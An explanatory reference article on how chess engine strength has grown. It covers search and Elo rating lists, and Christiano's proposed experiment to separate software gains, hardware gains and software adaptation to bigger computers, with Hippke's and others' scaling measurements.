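# Chess engine progress: better software, bigger hardware, and software adapted to bigger hardware

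## How chess engines work and how their strength is measured

Chess engines are programs that choose moves by searching possible continuations and scoring the resulting positions. They play far better today than they did in the 1990s. How much of that gain comes from better programs, how much from faster machines, and how much from programs rebuilt to exploit those machines?

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a computer with purpose-built chess hardware, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. Ordinary phones now run engines that dominate human players. When Regan surveyed the field in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, the highest rating any human had reached was Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and engines were already rated far above 3000 on the same kind of scale. Software and hardware both contribute to an engine's rating through the search, and the later arguments about how much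 each contributed are hard to follow without knowing roughly how a search works.

### The search

An engine has a routine that represents the board and generates the legal moves, an evaluation function, and a search that uses both. The evaluation function scores a single position without looking ahead, usually in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A knight or bishop counts for 300 to 350, a rook for about 500, and a queen for 850 to 1,000. The function also adjusts for factors such as king safety, mobility and weak pawns. A more detailed evaluation takes longer to compute, so programmers have always had to balance its quality against the number of positions the engine has time to score.

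In a small tree adapted from an example of Regan's, White has three legal moves, A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each. The program generates White's moves and Black's replies, then scores the resulting positions in pawns from White's point of view.

| White's move | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | After reply 3 | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 2 | skipped | skipped | at most 2 |
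| C | 7 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so each White move is worth the lowest score in its row. White then takes the move with the highest value, which is C. Passing scores back this way, taking the minimum on Black's turns and the maximum on White's, is called minimax search.

The skipped cells are replies that alpha-beta search does not need to score. Once the program has finished with A, White is sure of at least 3. The first reply to B holds White to at most 2, so B is worse than A whatever the other two replies are worth, and the program moves on to C without scoring them. The same reasoning works for Black. If this position were part of a larger tree in which Black had an earlier alternative that limited White to 6, and C had come out at 7, Black would avoid the whole position. The program could then skip any White moves it had not yet tried there.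 Alpha is the score White is already sure of, and beta is the limit Black can already impose on White's score. Alpha-beta returns the same value as a full minimax search.

The saving depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. In the table it scores seven of the nine end positions. If it had tried C first, it would have scored only five, because C guarantees White 4 and A and B could each have been rejected after one reply.

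Each position the program visits is called a node. A ply is one move by one side, and the depth of a search is the number of plies it looks ahead, so the little tree has depth 2. The effective branching factor is the number of nodes in a search to depth *d* divided by the number in a search to depth *d* − 1, which measures how much the work grows with each extra ply.

A typical chess position has 30 to 40 legal moves, so plain minimax searches about 35 times as many nodes with each extra ply. Alpha-beta with good move ordering searches far fewer, because it has to try every move for only one of the two sides. To show that a line is good for White, the program must check all of Black's defences, but it needs only one good White move against each. Full branching therefore occurs only at every second ply, and the number of nodes grows by a factor of about 6 per ply, which is roughly the square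 root of 35 and is the figure Regan gives. At depth 10, minimax searches 35^10 nodes, or nearly 3 × 10^15, while alpha-beta searches about 6^10, or 60 million. With a factor of 6, a machine six times as fast searches one ply deeper in the same time. Later programs reduced the factor below 6 by searching unpromising moves less deeply, but their results are no longer guaranteed to match full minimax.

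Engines search to depth 1, then 2, then 3, and so on, using the results of each round to order the moves for the next. They also store positions they have already searched in a transposition table, because different move orders often lead to the same position. For example, 1.d4 d5 2.c4 e6 and 1.c4 e6 2.d4 d5 give the same board. To recognise such repeats, the program assigns a fixed random 64-bit code to every combination of piece and square (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares make 768 codes), with a few more for castling rights, en passant and the side to move. It combines the codes that apply to a position into one key, which is quick to update because a move changes only a few of them. If the table holds an entry with the same key, searched at least as deeply as the program now needs, the program reuses the stored score instead of searching the position again. The table takes memory, which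 is one reason to compare machines on more than clock speed.

Depth is a poor measure for comparing two engines. Evaluation functions misjudge positions in the middle of an exchange of pieces, so engines extend such lines until the captures stop, and they also extend other forcing lines. Searching to depth 20 can therefore involve quite different work in different programs. Node counts are a safer comparison but still imperfect, since one engine may do much more computation per node than another. Nodes per second works best for comparing machines running the same engine. Stockfish, the free open-source engine that supplies much of the evidence on recent progress, has had a standard speed test command for this since version 17.1.

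### The Elo scale

Ratings convert game results into distances. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by *D* points, the Elo formula predicts the stronger player's average score per game, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

For *D* = 100, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), or 0.562, and the expected score is 1/1.562 = 0.64. For *D* = 400, the expected score is 1/1.1 = 0.909, which means the stronger side scores ten points for every one the weaker side scores. For *D* = 900, it is 1/1.0056 = 0.994. The formula uses only rating differences, so adding 500 to every rating on a list would not change any prediction, and the level of the scale has to be set by other means. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), whose list is the longest record of engine strength, set the level of its scale in 2000 using games between engines and humans.

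Testers use the formula in reverse to infer *D* from a score, but in lopsided matches a single game can change the estimate a lot. In a 100-game match between near-equals, half a point shifts the estimate by 3 or 4 Elo. A score of 99 out of 100, however, implies a gap of 798 Elo, and 99½ implies 920, so turning one loss into a draw raises the estimate by more than 120 points. For a score of 100 out of 100, the formula gives no finite estimate.

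Playing more games reduces the rating error only slowly. In a 2022 test by Stefan Pohl, who maintains an engine rating list, the engine Pedone 3 scored 99.3% over 2,000 games, and its rating still had an error of 75 points either way. By comparison, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists an error of 12 points for the engine PlentyChess, which scored 53% over 1,905 games.

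For this reason CCRL (Computer Chess Rating Lists), a team of testers who pool their games, advises against pairing engines more than about 400 points apart. Larger gaps are estimated through a chain of matches between more closely rated engines. The lowest of the 50 entries in *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022) is a dedicated chess computer with a 10 MHz processor, rated 1891, whose opponents averaged 1862. The highest is an engine rated 3575, whose opponents averaged 3447. Under the formula, the old machine would score one point in roughly 16,000 games against the top engine. Nobody could measure that 1,684-point gap directly, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the matches that connect the two through engines rated in between.

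If two engines released twenty years apart play on the same machine with equal time, the match may show little more than that the newer one wins nearly always. To measure how much stronger it is, an experimenter has to make the match more even, for instance by giving the older engine more time.

### What the rating lists hold fixed

A difference between two entries on a rating list can reflect the program, the machine, or both, depending on what the testers kept constant. SSDF rated each program together with the machine it ran on, at tournament time limits, and it moved to faster machines over time. The top entries on its list ran on a 90 MHz Pentium in the mid-1990s, a 1200 MHz Athlon from 2001, a four-core 2.4 GHz Intel chip from 2008 and an eight-core 3.6 GHz AMD chip from 2017.

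The list isolates software fairly well within one of those periods. From the end of 2001 to the end of 2007, every year-end leader used the same Athlon, and the top rating rose from 2709 to 2935. In 2008 it rose by another 303 points. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, a study of sudden jumps in technological trends, puts this at about four years of ordinary progress, the most notable break in the series. SSDF had introduced the four-core machine that year, and a much stronger program, Rybka 3, had also appeared. AI Impacts cites an earlier analysis by Katja Grace, who found that the average program on the list gained 120 points at the changeover, roughly the amount by which SSDF's jump exceeded the jump on lists that had kept their hardware. That would leave about 180 points for the new program. The estimate is sensible, but it relies on other lists because SSDF's leader column alone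 cannot separate the two causes.

SSDF sometimes lists the same engine on two machines, which only partly gets around the problem. In *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12*, moving from the four-core to the eight-core machine adds 37 points to Stockfish 9's rating, 77 to Pedone 3.1's and 19 to Chiron 5.01's. Each rating has an error of between 24 and 43 points, so these differences are too noisy to support much of a conclusion about any one engine.

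CCRL instead keeps the compute budget (the computation an engine may spend on a move) roughly constant and adjusts the clock. Its testers own different computers, so each runs a Stockfish 10 benchmark and sets the thinking time to match 40 moves in 15 minutes on a reference machine, a 3.5 GHz Intel i7-4770K. An older version of the rule used the engine Crafty as the benchmark and 40 moves in 40 minutes as the standard. Testers divided the benchmark time in seconds by 1.2 to get the minutes for 40 moves. A machine that took 48 seconds played at exactly 40 minutes, and a slower one that took 55 seconds got 46. Graham Banks, a CCRL tester, gave a later example in nimh's forum thread *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*. A colleague's overclocked i7 played 40 moves in 15 minutes, while an older four-core machine of the type SSDF adopted in 2008 needed 32 minutes for the same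 work.

CCRL also gives all engines in an event the same size of transposition table, with exceptions for multi-core versions. Engines start from general opening books of at most 12 moves, and they may not think on the opponent's time or learn from one game to the next.

So a rating difference between two single-core entries on a CCRL list is almost entirely due to software. Hardware can still have a small effect, because the scaling equalises the speed of the benchmark program, Stockfish 10, and other programs may gain more or less from a given processor. Stockfish 10 predates NNUE, the small neural network that Stockfish has used to score positions since version 12, so it benefits less from the instructions that speed up such networks on recent chips. The scaling also doesn't adjust for extra cores. Kirill Kryukov, who set up CCRL's statistics, explained that if an engine can use several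 processors, the benefit is credited to the engine and counts towards its rating.

### Matches between versions of one engine

Stockfish's developers test each release against an earlier one. They reported gains of up to 50 Elo for Stockfish 16 over 15, which their announcement describes as a self-play result, and up to 46 Elo for Stockfish 18 over 17. The site Next Chess Move uses a similar method with a fixed opponent, playing 20,000 games between each development build and Stockfish 14 (*Dev Builds » 20260905-0802*, 2026).

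Matches between two versions of the same engine are good at detecting small improvements but also exaggerate them, because the versions share most of their evaluation and search, including their mistakes. When both misevaluate a position in the same way, neither can exploit the other's error. The change between the versions, often a slightly deeper search of the same lines, then decides the games. An engine of a different design makes different mistakes and exposes weaknesses that both versions share, so the same change decides fewer games against it.

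A similar worry applies to whole rating lists when most of the engines on them resemble one another. In *ELO progression by year, period 2006-2021*, a forum thread started by Schröder (2021), the programmer H. G. Muller suggested that engine ratings might measure only tactical skill. He proposed testing conventional engines against Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), whose large neural network runs on a graphics card. Larry Kaufman, co-author of the engine Komodo, replied that he had already done this with programs from about 2000 Elo up to the strongest of the day. Rating gaps on the usual lists shrank by about a third when he measured them against Lc0, and he described the progress as real but overstated. He gave only the rounded result, without game counts, so the one-third figure is best treated as a very rough estimate.

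Kaufman also pointed to a distortion in the opposite direction. CCRL calculates ratings with BayesElo, a program that compresses rating gaps when many games end in draws, and top engines now draw very often. He tentatively guessed that this might halve recent gains compared with the ordinary Elo formula. The size of an Elo point therefore varies across lists, opponents and rating programs, so a sum of release-to-release gains is not directly comparable with a hardware gain from another source.

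### The trend since 1984

The Novag Super Constellation, a table-top chess computer with a 4 MHz processor, led SSDF's list at the end of 1984 with a rating of 1631 Elo. Stockfish 12, running on the eight-core machine, led at the end of 2020 with 3573, a rise of 1,942 points, or about 54 a year. AI Impacts treated the series up to 2018 as a straight line and found no jump equal to ten years of progress. SSDF stopped publishing at the end of 2023, with Lc0 on a graphics card in first place at 3586.

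No current list continues that series on the same scale. CCRL's (2026) blitz list of 16 May put Stockfish 17.1, running on eight processors, first at 3792, with an error of 10. Subtracting 1631 from this rating would be a mistake because the scales differ. Another testing group's February list, given by Schüle (2026) in *CEGT*, rated Stockfish 18 on one processor at 3612. In September, Banks listed the same version at 4093 for Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions, and at 3829 for a related variant. These three ratings are for the same engine but involve different opponents, rules and zero points.

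The latest release, Stockfish 19, dates from 5 September 2026. In the Stockfish announcement, its developers report a gain of up to 44 Elo over Stockfish 18, an expected score of about 56%, and more than three times as many game pairs won as lost. They again tested the engine against its own predecessor. CCRL was only starting its matches between Stockfish 19 and other engines when Banks posted his update on the day of the release.

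## Three sources of progress and the two matches that would separate them

Even when testers hold the machine constant, as CCRL's do, the size of the software gains they measure depends on the machine they choose. Programmers write and test an engine for the computers of their own time, and some of their improvements help only on such computers. In version 17, for example, the Stockfish developers improved how the program uses memory on large servers, typically two-processor machines with more than 100 cores. They measured speed-ups of up to 2.8 times on these servers and expected no benefit on typical home computers.

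*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021) splits chess engine progress into three sources: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, posted the question on the forum LessWrong in July 2021, after a discussion with the researcher Carl Shulman. He wanted to know how much a large investment in software research achieves, mainly as evidence for forecasting AI. Adaptation matters for this because hiring more programmers would not, by itself, have produced gains that appear only on bigger machines.

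Christiano thought it easy to separate better software from bigger computers using public information, and hard to measure adaptation. The separation is a little harder than he suggested, since SSDF's jump in 2008 mixed the two. Comparisons on fixed hardware also include some adaptation. CCRL's reference processor was a good consumer chip in 2013, so a 1997 engine tested on it gets a far bigger computer than its developers had. Part of its deficit against a modern engine therefore comes from the modern engine being better adapted to bigger hardware. Christiano expected the usual measures of software progress to fall somewhere between the two figures he wanted, and to shift with the test hardware.

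### The two matches

His experiment needs two engines from very different times, each close to the best of its day. It also needs each engine's native hardware, the typical machine it was written for.

In the new-on-old match, the old engine plays on its native hardware, and the experimenter cuts the new engine's compute until it barely matches the old one. In the old-on-new match, the new engine plays on its native hardware, and the experimenter raises the old engine's compute until it matches the new one. Christiano asks how much compute each engine needs to "beat" the other, but the practical target is an even score, where rating estimates are most stable.

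He made up two results as an illustration. The new engine might win with only 1% of the old hardware, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the new hardware to compete. The new-on-old match would measure the absolute software improvement on the task the old engine's developers were working on. The old-on-new match would measure that improvement combined with adaptation to the new hardware.

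### The compute ratio

Christiano gives no formulas, and the notation here is this reference's own. Let C_old(L) be the compute per move that the old engine needs to play at level L, and C_new(L) the compute that the new engine needs. The compute ratio is

R(L) = C_old(L) / C_new(L)

Two levels matter. The old level is the strength of the old engine on its native hardware, and the new level is the strength of the new engine on its own. R at the old level is the absolute software improvement. R at the new level is that improvement multiplied by adaptation, so

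adaptation = R(new level) / R(old level)

To apply Christiano's figures, we count the old machine's budget as 1 unit of compute per move. We also assume that the new machine allows 1,000 units, though the ratios don't depend on that number.

| Level of play | Old engine needs | New engine needs | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old level | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| New level | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The new engine needs 1/100 as much computation as the old one to reach the old level and 1/10,000 as much to reach the new level, so adaptation is 10,000 / 100 = 100.

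Without adaptation, R would be the same at every level. Suppose a programmer rewrites an engine so that it handles each node in half the time on every machine, and changes nothing else. Every level of play would take half as much compute as before, so R would be 2 at every level. In the table, a constant R of 100 would mean that the old engine could reach the new level with 100,000 units instead of 10 million, and both matches would give the same answer. On a graph of strength against the logarithm of compute, the new engine's curve would be the old one's shifted sideways by a fixed distance. With adaptation, that distance grows with strength.

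The three sources multiply. To play at the new level, the old engine needs 10 million times the compute of its native machine, a factor of 1,000 for bigger computers, times 100 for better software, times 100 for adaptation. The same progress takes a smaller increase in the new engine's compute, from 0.01 units to 1,000. That factor of 100,000 is the 1,000 for computers times the 100 for software. Adaptation counts only toward the compute the old engine would need to catch up.

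### A ratio that grows with the budget

The Stockfish project has measured something very close to R(L). *Useful data*, a page of its test results, gives the "equivalent time odds" between Stockfish 14 and Stockfish 17, which is the multiple of Stockfish 17's thinking time that Stockfish 14 needs for an even score. The multiple is about 6 when Stockfish 17 has 10 seconds for the game plus 0.1 seconds a move, and 16 when it has 60 seconds plus 0.6.

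The figure of 6 comes from matches on both sides of an even score. From one set of openings, Stockfish 14 was 7 Elo behind with six times the time and 18 Elo ahead with eight times. The figure of 16 looks like an extrapolation. In the published results for the longer games, Stockfish 14 had at most eight times the time, and it was still 46 Elo behind. The trend in those results does point to about 16, but nobody appears to have played a match with that handicap.

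This growth doesn't show up in the rating gaps. With equal time, Stockfish 17 led by 165 Elo in the fast games and 164 in the slower ones. With a second set of openings, its lead fell from 108 to 72. Extra time adds less strength in longer games, so the older version needs a larger multiple of the time to make up the same deficit.

The same result shows that R can grow even if nobody tailored the program to a larger machine. This can happen when the search tree grows more slowly with each extra ply, because the saving compounds with depth. In the node counts that *Useful data* gives for searches from the starting position, Stockfish 10 needed about 7 times as many nodes as Stockfish 17 to reach depth 20, 21 times as many for depth 30, and 338 times as many for depth 49. Depth is a poor measure for comparing versions, so these ratios are not values of R, but they show how one kind of improvement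 can help more at larger budgets. The quotient counts all such growth as adaptation, along with changes that programmers made specifically for big machines, such as the server speed-up.

### What the quotient takes for granted

The calculation assumes that each engine runs properly on hardware its authors didn't have in mind. A new engine on a tiny machine may waste time on features that help only in deep searches, and an old engine on a modern machine may lose time to the software that lets it run there. Christiano wanted experimenters to exclude such overhead and estimate how long the computation should take.

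He also saw that the new-on-old match understates software progress to the extent that people have stopped working on the old task. If programmers had kept competing on 1995 computers for another 25 years, they would probably have produced an engine that needed less than 1% of the old hardware, which would have put R at the old level above 100. The match should use the best program that could be written for the old machine, but the only programs available are those that happen to run on it. Christiano would therefore accept whichever modern engine works best on very small computers, even if it differs from the one in the old-on-new match. Ideally it would come from a team still working on engines for such computers.

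Nobody has measured how large the shortfall is. Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, guessed that an unchanged modern engine leaves perhaps "a factor of a few" unused on old machines. In the discussion below his post, he explained that developers tune engines to win tournaments, where an engine searches many millions of nodes per move, and test most changes in fast games, where it searches a few million. As far as he knew, nobody optimises for searches smaller than that, though he suggested asking a Stockfish developer. By his figures, Stockfish 8 searches about 6,200 nodes a second on a 75 MHz Pentium, or roughly 140,000 in the 22.5 seconds allowed per move in his reference games, which is well below the range he thought anyone tunes for.

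Both kinds of failure make adaptation look larger than it is, because a new engine that fits the old machine badly lowers R at the old level, and an old engine that runs badly on the new machine raises R at the new level. If a specialist could make Christiano's imaginary new engine three times as efficient on the old machine, R there would be 300, and adaptation would fall from 100 to 33. If half of the old engine's compute on the modern machine were also overhead, R at the new level would be 5,000, and adaptation would fall further, to 17. A measured quotient is therefore better read as an upper estimate unless the experimenter has dealt with both problems.

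Compute also has to be comparable on both sides. Christiano expected this to be awkward across 25 years of processors. He suggested using only consumer chips, where he hoped the uncertainty would be within about a factor of two, and running the old-hardware side on a single processor. Hippke was less optimistic about old machines, estimating an error of "a factor of a few" in matching node speeds to years before 2000.

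In the discussion under his post, Christiano said he would ideally have four numbers and four graphs. The numbers are the nodes per second of each engine on each machine. The graphs plot each engine's rating against nodes per move, once with the old machine's memory and once with the new machine's. If nodes were a poor unit, another would do, provided that the computation required rose in proportion to it.

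Hippke, replying there, had in mind a simpler test to divide the total Elo gain between hardware and software. It would rate a 1997 engine and a 2021 engine, each on a 1997 PC and a 2021 PC. The four ratings would show how much Elo each engine gains from the newer PC, and how much stronger the newer engine is on each PC. They would not give R, because the experimenter needs the curves to find how much compute it takes to close either gap.

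### Choosing the engines and machines

Christiano proposed using the version of Fritz that won the 1995 World Computer Chess Championship as the old side, running on the hardware it used there. Game AI Forum's *8th World Computer Chess Championship* lists that hardware as a 90 MHz Pentium. Fritz and Star Socrates both scored 4 out of 5, Fritz won the play-off, and a prototype of Deep Blue finished half a point behind them. Christiano considered Fritz a good example of programmers making full use of the computing resources available to them. He also wanted to avoid comparing a very expensive old machine with a cheap modern one, which counts against using Deep Blue.

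For the new side he proposed the version of Stockfish that won Season 20 of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), again on its tournament hardware. This choice fits his own rules badly. *The 20th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC20*, a journal report on the event, describes a server with four Xeon processors, 88 cores and 128 GiB of memory, plus another terabyte of memory for endgame tables. Comparing that server with a 1995 PC reverses the mismatch he wanted to avoid. The larger machine would also affect the answer, because it raises the new level, and R may be higher there. Adaptation therefore depends on the two machines as well as the two engines. An experimenter who chose a good desktop computer as the native hardware of 2021 could get a smaller figure from the same programs.

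Working versions of old engines are also hard to find. One commenter found that the oldest available version of Cray Blitz, the 1983 world computer champion, dated from 1989 and didn't support the standard interface that modern testing tools use. Christiano would accept an engine from 2000 or earlier that had been state of the art and would keep improving reasonably smoothly with more compute.

### Memory

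Old machines had less memory as well as less speed. A contributor to the forum thread *The future of computer chess* pointed out that early dedicated chess computers had too little memory for some techniques. Slowing a modern engine to 1995 speed therefore doesn't fully reproduce a 1995 computer if the engine keeps a modern transposition table. For this reason, Christiano asked experimenters to match the old machine's memory in the new-on-old match. He was unsure how memory should scale with compute, and suggested keeping the two in a fixed ratio if nobody had a more realistic idea.

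One commenter believed that the large tables of modern engines made adaptation "quite a large component" of progress. Hippke thought table size was worth only a few Elo. The measurements in *Useful data* suggest that the effect of table size depends on how many positions the engine has to store. In games of 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds a move, cutting Stockfish 15.1's table from 64 MB to 16 MB made no measurable difference, and cutting it to 1 MB lowered its rating by 48 Elo. In games four times as long, cutting the table from 256 MB to 16 MB lowered the rating by 21 Elo, and cutting it to 1 MB lowered it by 95. A modern engine on a mid-1990s PC would search so few positions that a small table would probably weaken it only a little.

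Fitting the program itself into memory may be harder. Another commenter claimed that NNUE needs more memory than a 1997 machine had and recommended Stockfish 11, the last version without NNUE.

### Knowledge from large computers

An engine can also draw on computation done long before the game. Opening books store good early moves, and endgame tables store the exact result of every position with only a few pieces left. Christiano wanted to exclude such knowledge if producing it took more compute than the old engine's developers could have obtained, or at least to measure its influence. Otherwise, gains that came from big computers would be counted as gains from better programming.

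Opening books and endgame tables are easy to switch off, and they matter little. Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) describes the effect of opening books as small and puts the gain from a seven-piece set of endgame tables, which takes up 140 terabytes, at about 50 Elo. In the Stockfish project's tests, six-piece tables added between 14 and 17 Elo for versions 6 to 11, and under 3 for version 15.

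Learned evaluation can't be switched off in the same way, because the engine can't score a position without it. The Stockfish developers say that the training system introduced with version 18 makes it practical to train networks on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Lc0. C_new(L) includes none of that computation, because it covers only computation done during a game. A commenter who knew Go engines better than chess engines gave an extreme case. He said that the Go program KataGo, running on one processor core and trying a single line per move, plays at a strong amateur level that older programs can't reach even on large clusters. R at that level would have no finite value, and nearly all the advantage would come from training.

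When another reader brought up NNUE, Christiano answered that he had been imagining a version of Stockfish from before NNUE. But his default choice already used it, since Stockfish had adopted NNUE before TCEC Season 20 began. Using an earlier version removes most of the problem but perhaps not all of it, because the developers were already testing each change over thousands of fast games, which also takes a lot of computing.

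### Time controls and a third engine

Christiano wanted similar time controls in both eras. If one period's tournaments were much slower, he preferred to shorten their time control to one that authors could have used in their own experiments. He was willing to ignore pondering (thinking during the opponent's turn) because it could change the result by a factor of two at most. Hippke estimated that pondering is worth only about 30% more thinking time, because an engine guesses the opponent's next move correctly about 60% of the time.

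Christiano also asked for a check against a third engine, since he saw many ways in which a contest between just two programs could go wrong. R(L) treats the level of play as a single quantity, so two engines that score evenly against each other should also score equally against any other engine, but they may not. The choice of starting positions can also change how much more thinking time one engine needs to match the other. In the fast games between Stockfish 14 and 17, it was between six and eight times as much with one set of openings and between four and six times with the other. Tests between closely related programs may also give a different rating gap than tests against a wider field. Hippke noted that the Stockfish team's own tests put version 13 ahead of version 3 by 631 Elo, while the CCRL list, which includes many other engines, put the gap at 379.

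The old-on-new match may take too long. At the pace of the TCEC final, two hours plus 10 seconds a move, an engine has a little over two minutes per move in a 60-move game. Ten thousand times that is 15 days a move, or about two and a half years for one side of one game. Extra processors might not help, because, as Hippke noted, almost all engines before about 1996 used multiple processors poorly or not at all. Even if the starting pace were one second a move, the old engine would need nearly three hours for each move. Christiano suggested playing just a few games if the match would take too long, and accepting rough bounds.

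### The prizes and the missing half

Christiano offered at least $1,000 for any plausible version of the experiment, or for public information from which he could work out a similar number. He offered $10,000 for a clean and convincing version with transparent methods, and planned to wait before paying in full so that others could submit replications and objections. He also offered $100 to $1,000 for related work, such as estimating the total investment in chess engine research or finding a usable copy of an old engine. He warned entrants that his decisions would be "completely unaccountable".

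The writer Gwern soon pointed Christiano to experiments that Hippke had published in August 2020, in which a modern engine played with its compute cut to the level of 1990s machines. Christiano said he would probably pay Hippke $1,000 for that work and Gwern $100 for the link. He would probably have offered about $3,000 for the experiment if it had not already existed.

He then listed what was missing. Hippke had not run old engines on new hardware, so there was no figure for R at the new level and no way to calculate adaptation. Christiano also wanted the raw data, in enough detail for others to reproduce the results, and more careful controls for memory and endgame tables. He would invite criticism of the numbers before awarding the rest of the money. Anyone who supplied everything missing could still earn the $10,000. Hippke replied that he had kept his data and scripts and thought the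 work would be straightforward. He published two follow-up posts on 15 and 16 July.

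## What more computing power buys an unchanged engine

One of the graphs Christiano asked for requires keeping the program fixed and changing only its compute. The usual method is self-play, in which an engine plays a copy of itself that has half the time, half the nodes or one ply less. The measured gains range from 14 to over 300 Elo per doubling, although people often quote a single figure, such as 50 or 70 Elo for each doubling of speed.

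### Belle and the value of a ply

Ken Thompson pioneered the method in the early 1980s with Belle, a machine with special chess hardware that was then the world computer champion. In his first experiment, versions of Belle searching 3 to 8 plies deep played only versions one ply deeper or shallower. Each extra ply added 246 Elo on average, with no sign that the gains shrank at greater depths. In a second experiment, with Joe Condon, versions searching 4 to 9 plies all played one another. The average gain was 217 Elo per ply, with a hint of smaller gains from depth 6 onwards. If each extra ply multiplies the nodes searched by about 6, or 2.6 doublings, Belle gained roughly 85 to 95 Elo per doubling.

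A constant gain per ply would explain why engine ratings rose in a nearly straight line for decades. Prost (2012) makes this argument in *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society*, using Thompson's figure of about 200 Elo per ply. Computers get faster exponentially and the search tree grows exponentially with depth, so engines gain plies, and therefore Elo, at a steady rate. If the gain per ply falls with depth, the argument fails, and better software must account for a growing share of the steady rise.

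Thompson's experiments could not show whether it falls, because each match lasted only 20 games. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, reviewed seven such experiments and concluded that none included enough games to measure the differences reliably. By his method, a score of 15 out of 20 implies a gap of 191 Elo, with a 95% range from about 40 to nearly 480. He estimated that a reliable measurement needs at least 1,000 games per match.

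Heinz then played 14,650 games between copies of Fritz 6, a leading commercial engine, in seven matches. The version searching 7 plies beat the 6-ply version by 169 Elo, but the 12-ply version beat the 11-ply version by only 84. At 95% confidence, the gains in the four deepest matches were smaller than those in the two shallowest. The deeper searcher lost about 11% of its games throughout, but its draws rose from 31% to 52% as depth increased, so its wins fell.

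The Elo gained per ply differs between programs because a ply involves different work in each. In *Experiments*, a collection of his own tests, Schröder found that Stockfish 9 gained 20 Elo from depth 2 to 3, 254 from depth 8 to 9, and 29 from depth 20 to 21. His older engine, ProDeo, gained 340 from depth 2 to 3. For this reason, later experimenters mostly measured search in nodes or time.

### Hippke's ladder

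Hippke's 2021 experiment covers the widest range of computing power for a Stockfish version. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* starts from Stockfish 8's CCRL rating of 3302, at 40 moves in 15 minutes on a 2.4 GHz Athlon. The engine has 22.5 seconds per move and searches about 777,000 nodes a second on that processor, so the rating corresponds to about 17.5 million nodes per move. A newer machine running ten times as fast can search that many nodes in 2.24 seconds per move, or 90 seconds for 40 moves.

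He then had the engine play itself at 90 seconds against 45, and kept halving both times. The first half of the matches had 100 games each, and the second half had 1,000 each. Each rating is the previous one minus the rating gap measured in the match.

The last column of the table comes from *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, in which Laskos ran a similar experiment with the commercial engine Houdini 3, limiting nodes instead of time. His budgets are 6 or 7% smaller than the Stockfish budgets in the same rows. He ran 5,000 games for each of the six smallest doublings, about 2,000 for each of the next three and 1,000 for the rest.

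| Thousand nodes per move | Stockfish 8 rating | Stockfish 8 gain from the last doubling | Houdini 3 gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1903 | – | 303 |
| 8.5 | 2238 | 335 | 280 |
| 17.1 | 2439 | 201 | 237 |
| 34.1 | 2716 | 277 | 208 |
| 68.3 | 2802 | 86 | 179 |
| 136.5 | 2977 | 175 | 156 |
| 273.1 | 3030 | 53 | 136 |
| 546.1 | 3097 | 67 | 134 |
| 1,092.3 | 3205 | 108 | 115 |
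| 2,184.5 | 3240 | 35 | 93 |
| 4,369.1 | 3268 | 28 | 79 |
| 8,738.2 | 3288 | 20 | 78 |
| 17,476.4 | 3302 | 14 | – |

Stockfish 8 lost only 97 Elo when its budget fell 16-fold from the highest level, 17.5 million nodes, to 1.1 million. It lost 899 Elo when its budget fell 16-fold from 68,000 nodes to the lowest level, 4,300.

Stockfish and Houdini gained similar amounts of Elo from extra nodes at the smallest budgets. Over the four doublings from about 4,000 nodes to about 68,000, Houdini gained 904 Elo. From there to about a million nodes, Stockfish gained 403 and Houdini 541. Over the next three doublings, Stockfish gained 83 and Houdini 250. Hippke wrote that Houdini's gains dropped below 70 Elo once the budget exceeded 4 million nodes, but Laskos later added a twelfth doubling, from 4 to 8 million, and Houdini gained 78.

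### Why the two engines part at the top

Noise explains some of the gap. The top step of the Stockfish ladder, 14 Elo, corresponds to a score of 52 out of 100. Even if four out of five games were drawn, the margin of error would be about 30 Elo either way for that step and about 60 for the top four steps together. The true loss from the 16-fold cut could therefore be anywhere from 40 to 160 Elo. That range is still below Houdini's 250 Elo for only three doublings, and far below 899.

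The lowest steps are also uneven. A gain of 86 falls between gains of 175 and 277, which is a larger dip than chance should produce in the 1,000-game matches Hippke played there. The clock is one possible cause, because 4,300 nodes take about half a millisecond at his assumed speed, and small delays in the software running the match could distort the result. Laskos limited nodes instead of time, which avoids this problem, and his gains fall smoothly from step to step.

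Stockfish might simply level off earlier than Houdini, as Hippke thought, but other tests of Stockfish don't support so flat a top. Schröder's self-play matches with Stockfish 9, the next version, gave these gains for twice the time:

| Slower side's time for 40 moves | Gain from doubling | Draws | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 109 | 55% | 1,000 |
| 1 minute | 83 | 61% | 500 |
| 5 minutes | 46 | 65% | 200 |
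| 20 minutes | 45 | 67% | 100 |

The matches at longer time controls had too few games to show whether the gain had stopped falling, but all four results are well above 14. In an older Stockfish test listed in *Useful data*, a single-threaded engine with eight times as much time beat its copy by 218 Elo over 1,000 games, or 73 Elo per doubling. The copy with less time still had 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds a move, which is not especially small.

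The openings may explain much of the difference. Hippke's example command for running the matches doesn't load any, so the games would all have begun from the ordinary starting position, where strong engines usually draw. In the tests of Stockfish 14 against Stockfish 17, the older version's time was raised from 60 seconds to 480 while its opponent's stayed fixed. Its score improved by 118 Elo (39 per doubling) when games started from openings that give one side an advantage, but by only 64 Elo (21 per doubling) when they started from more balanced ones.

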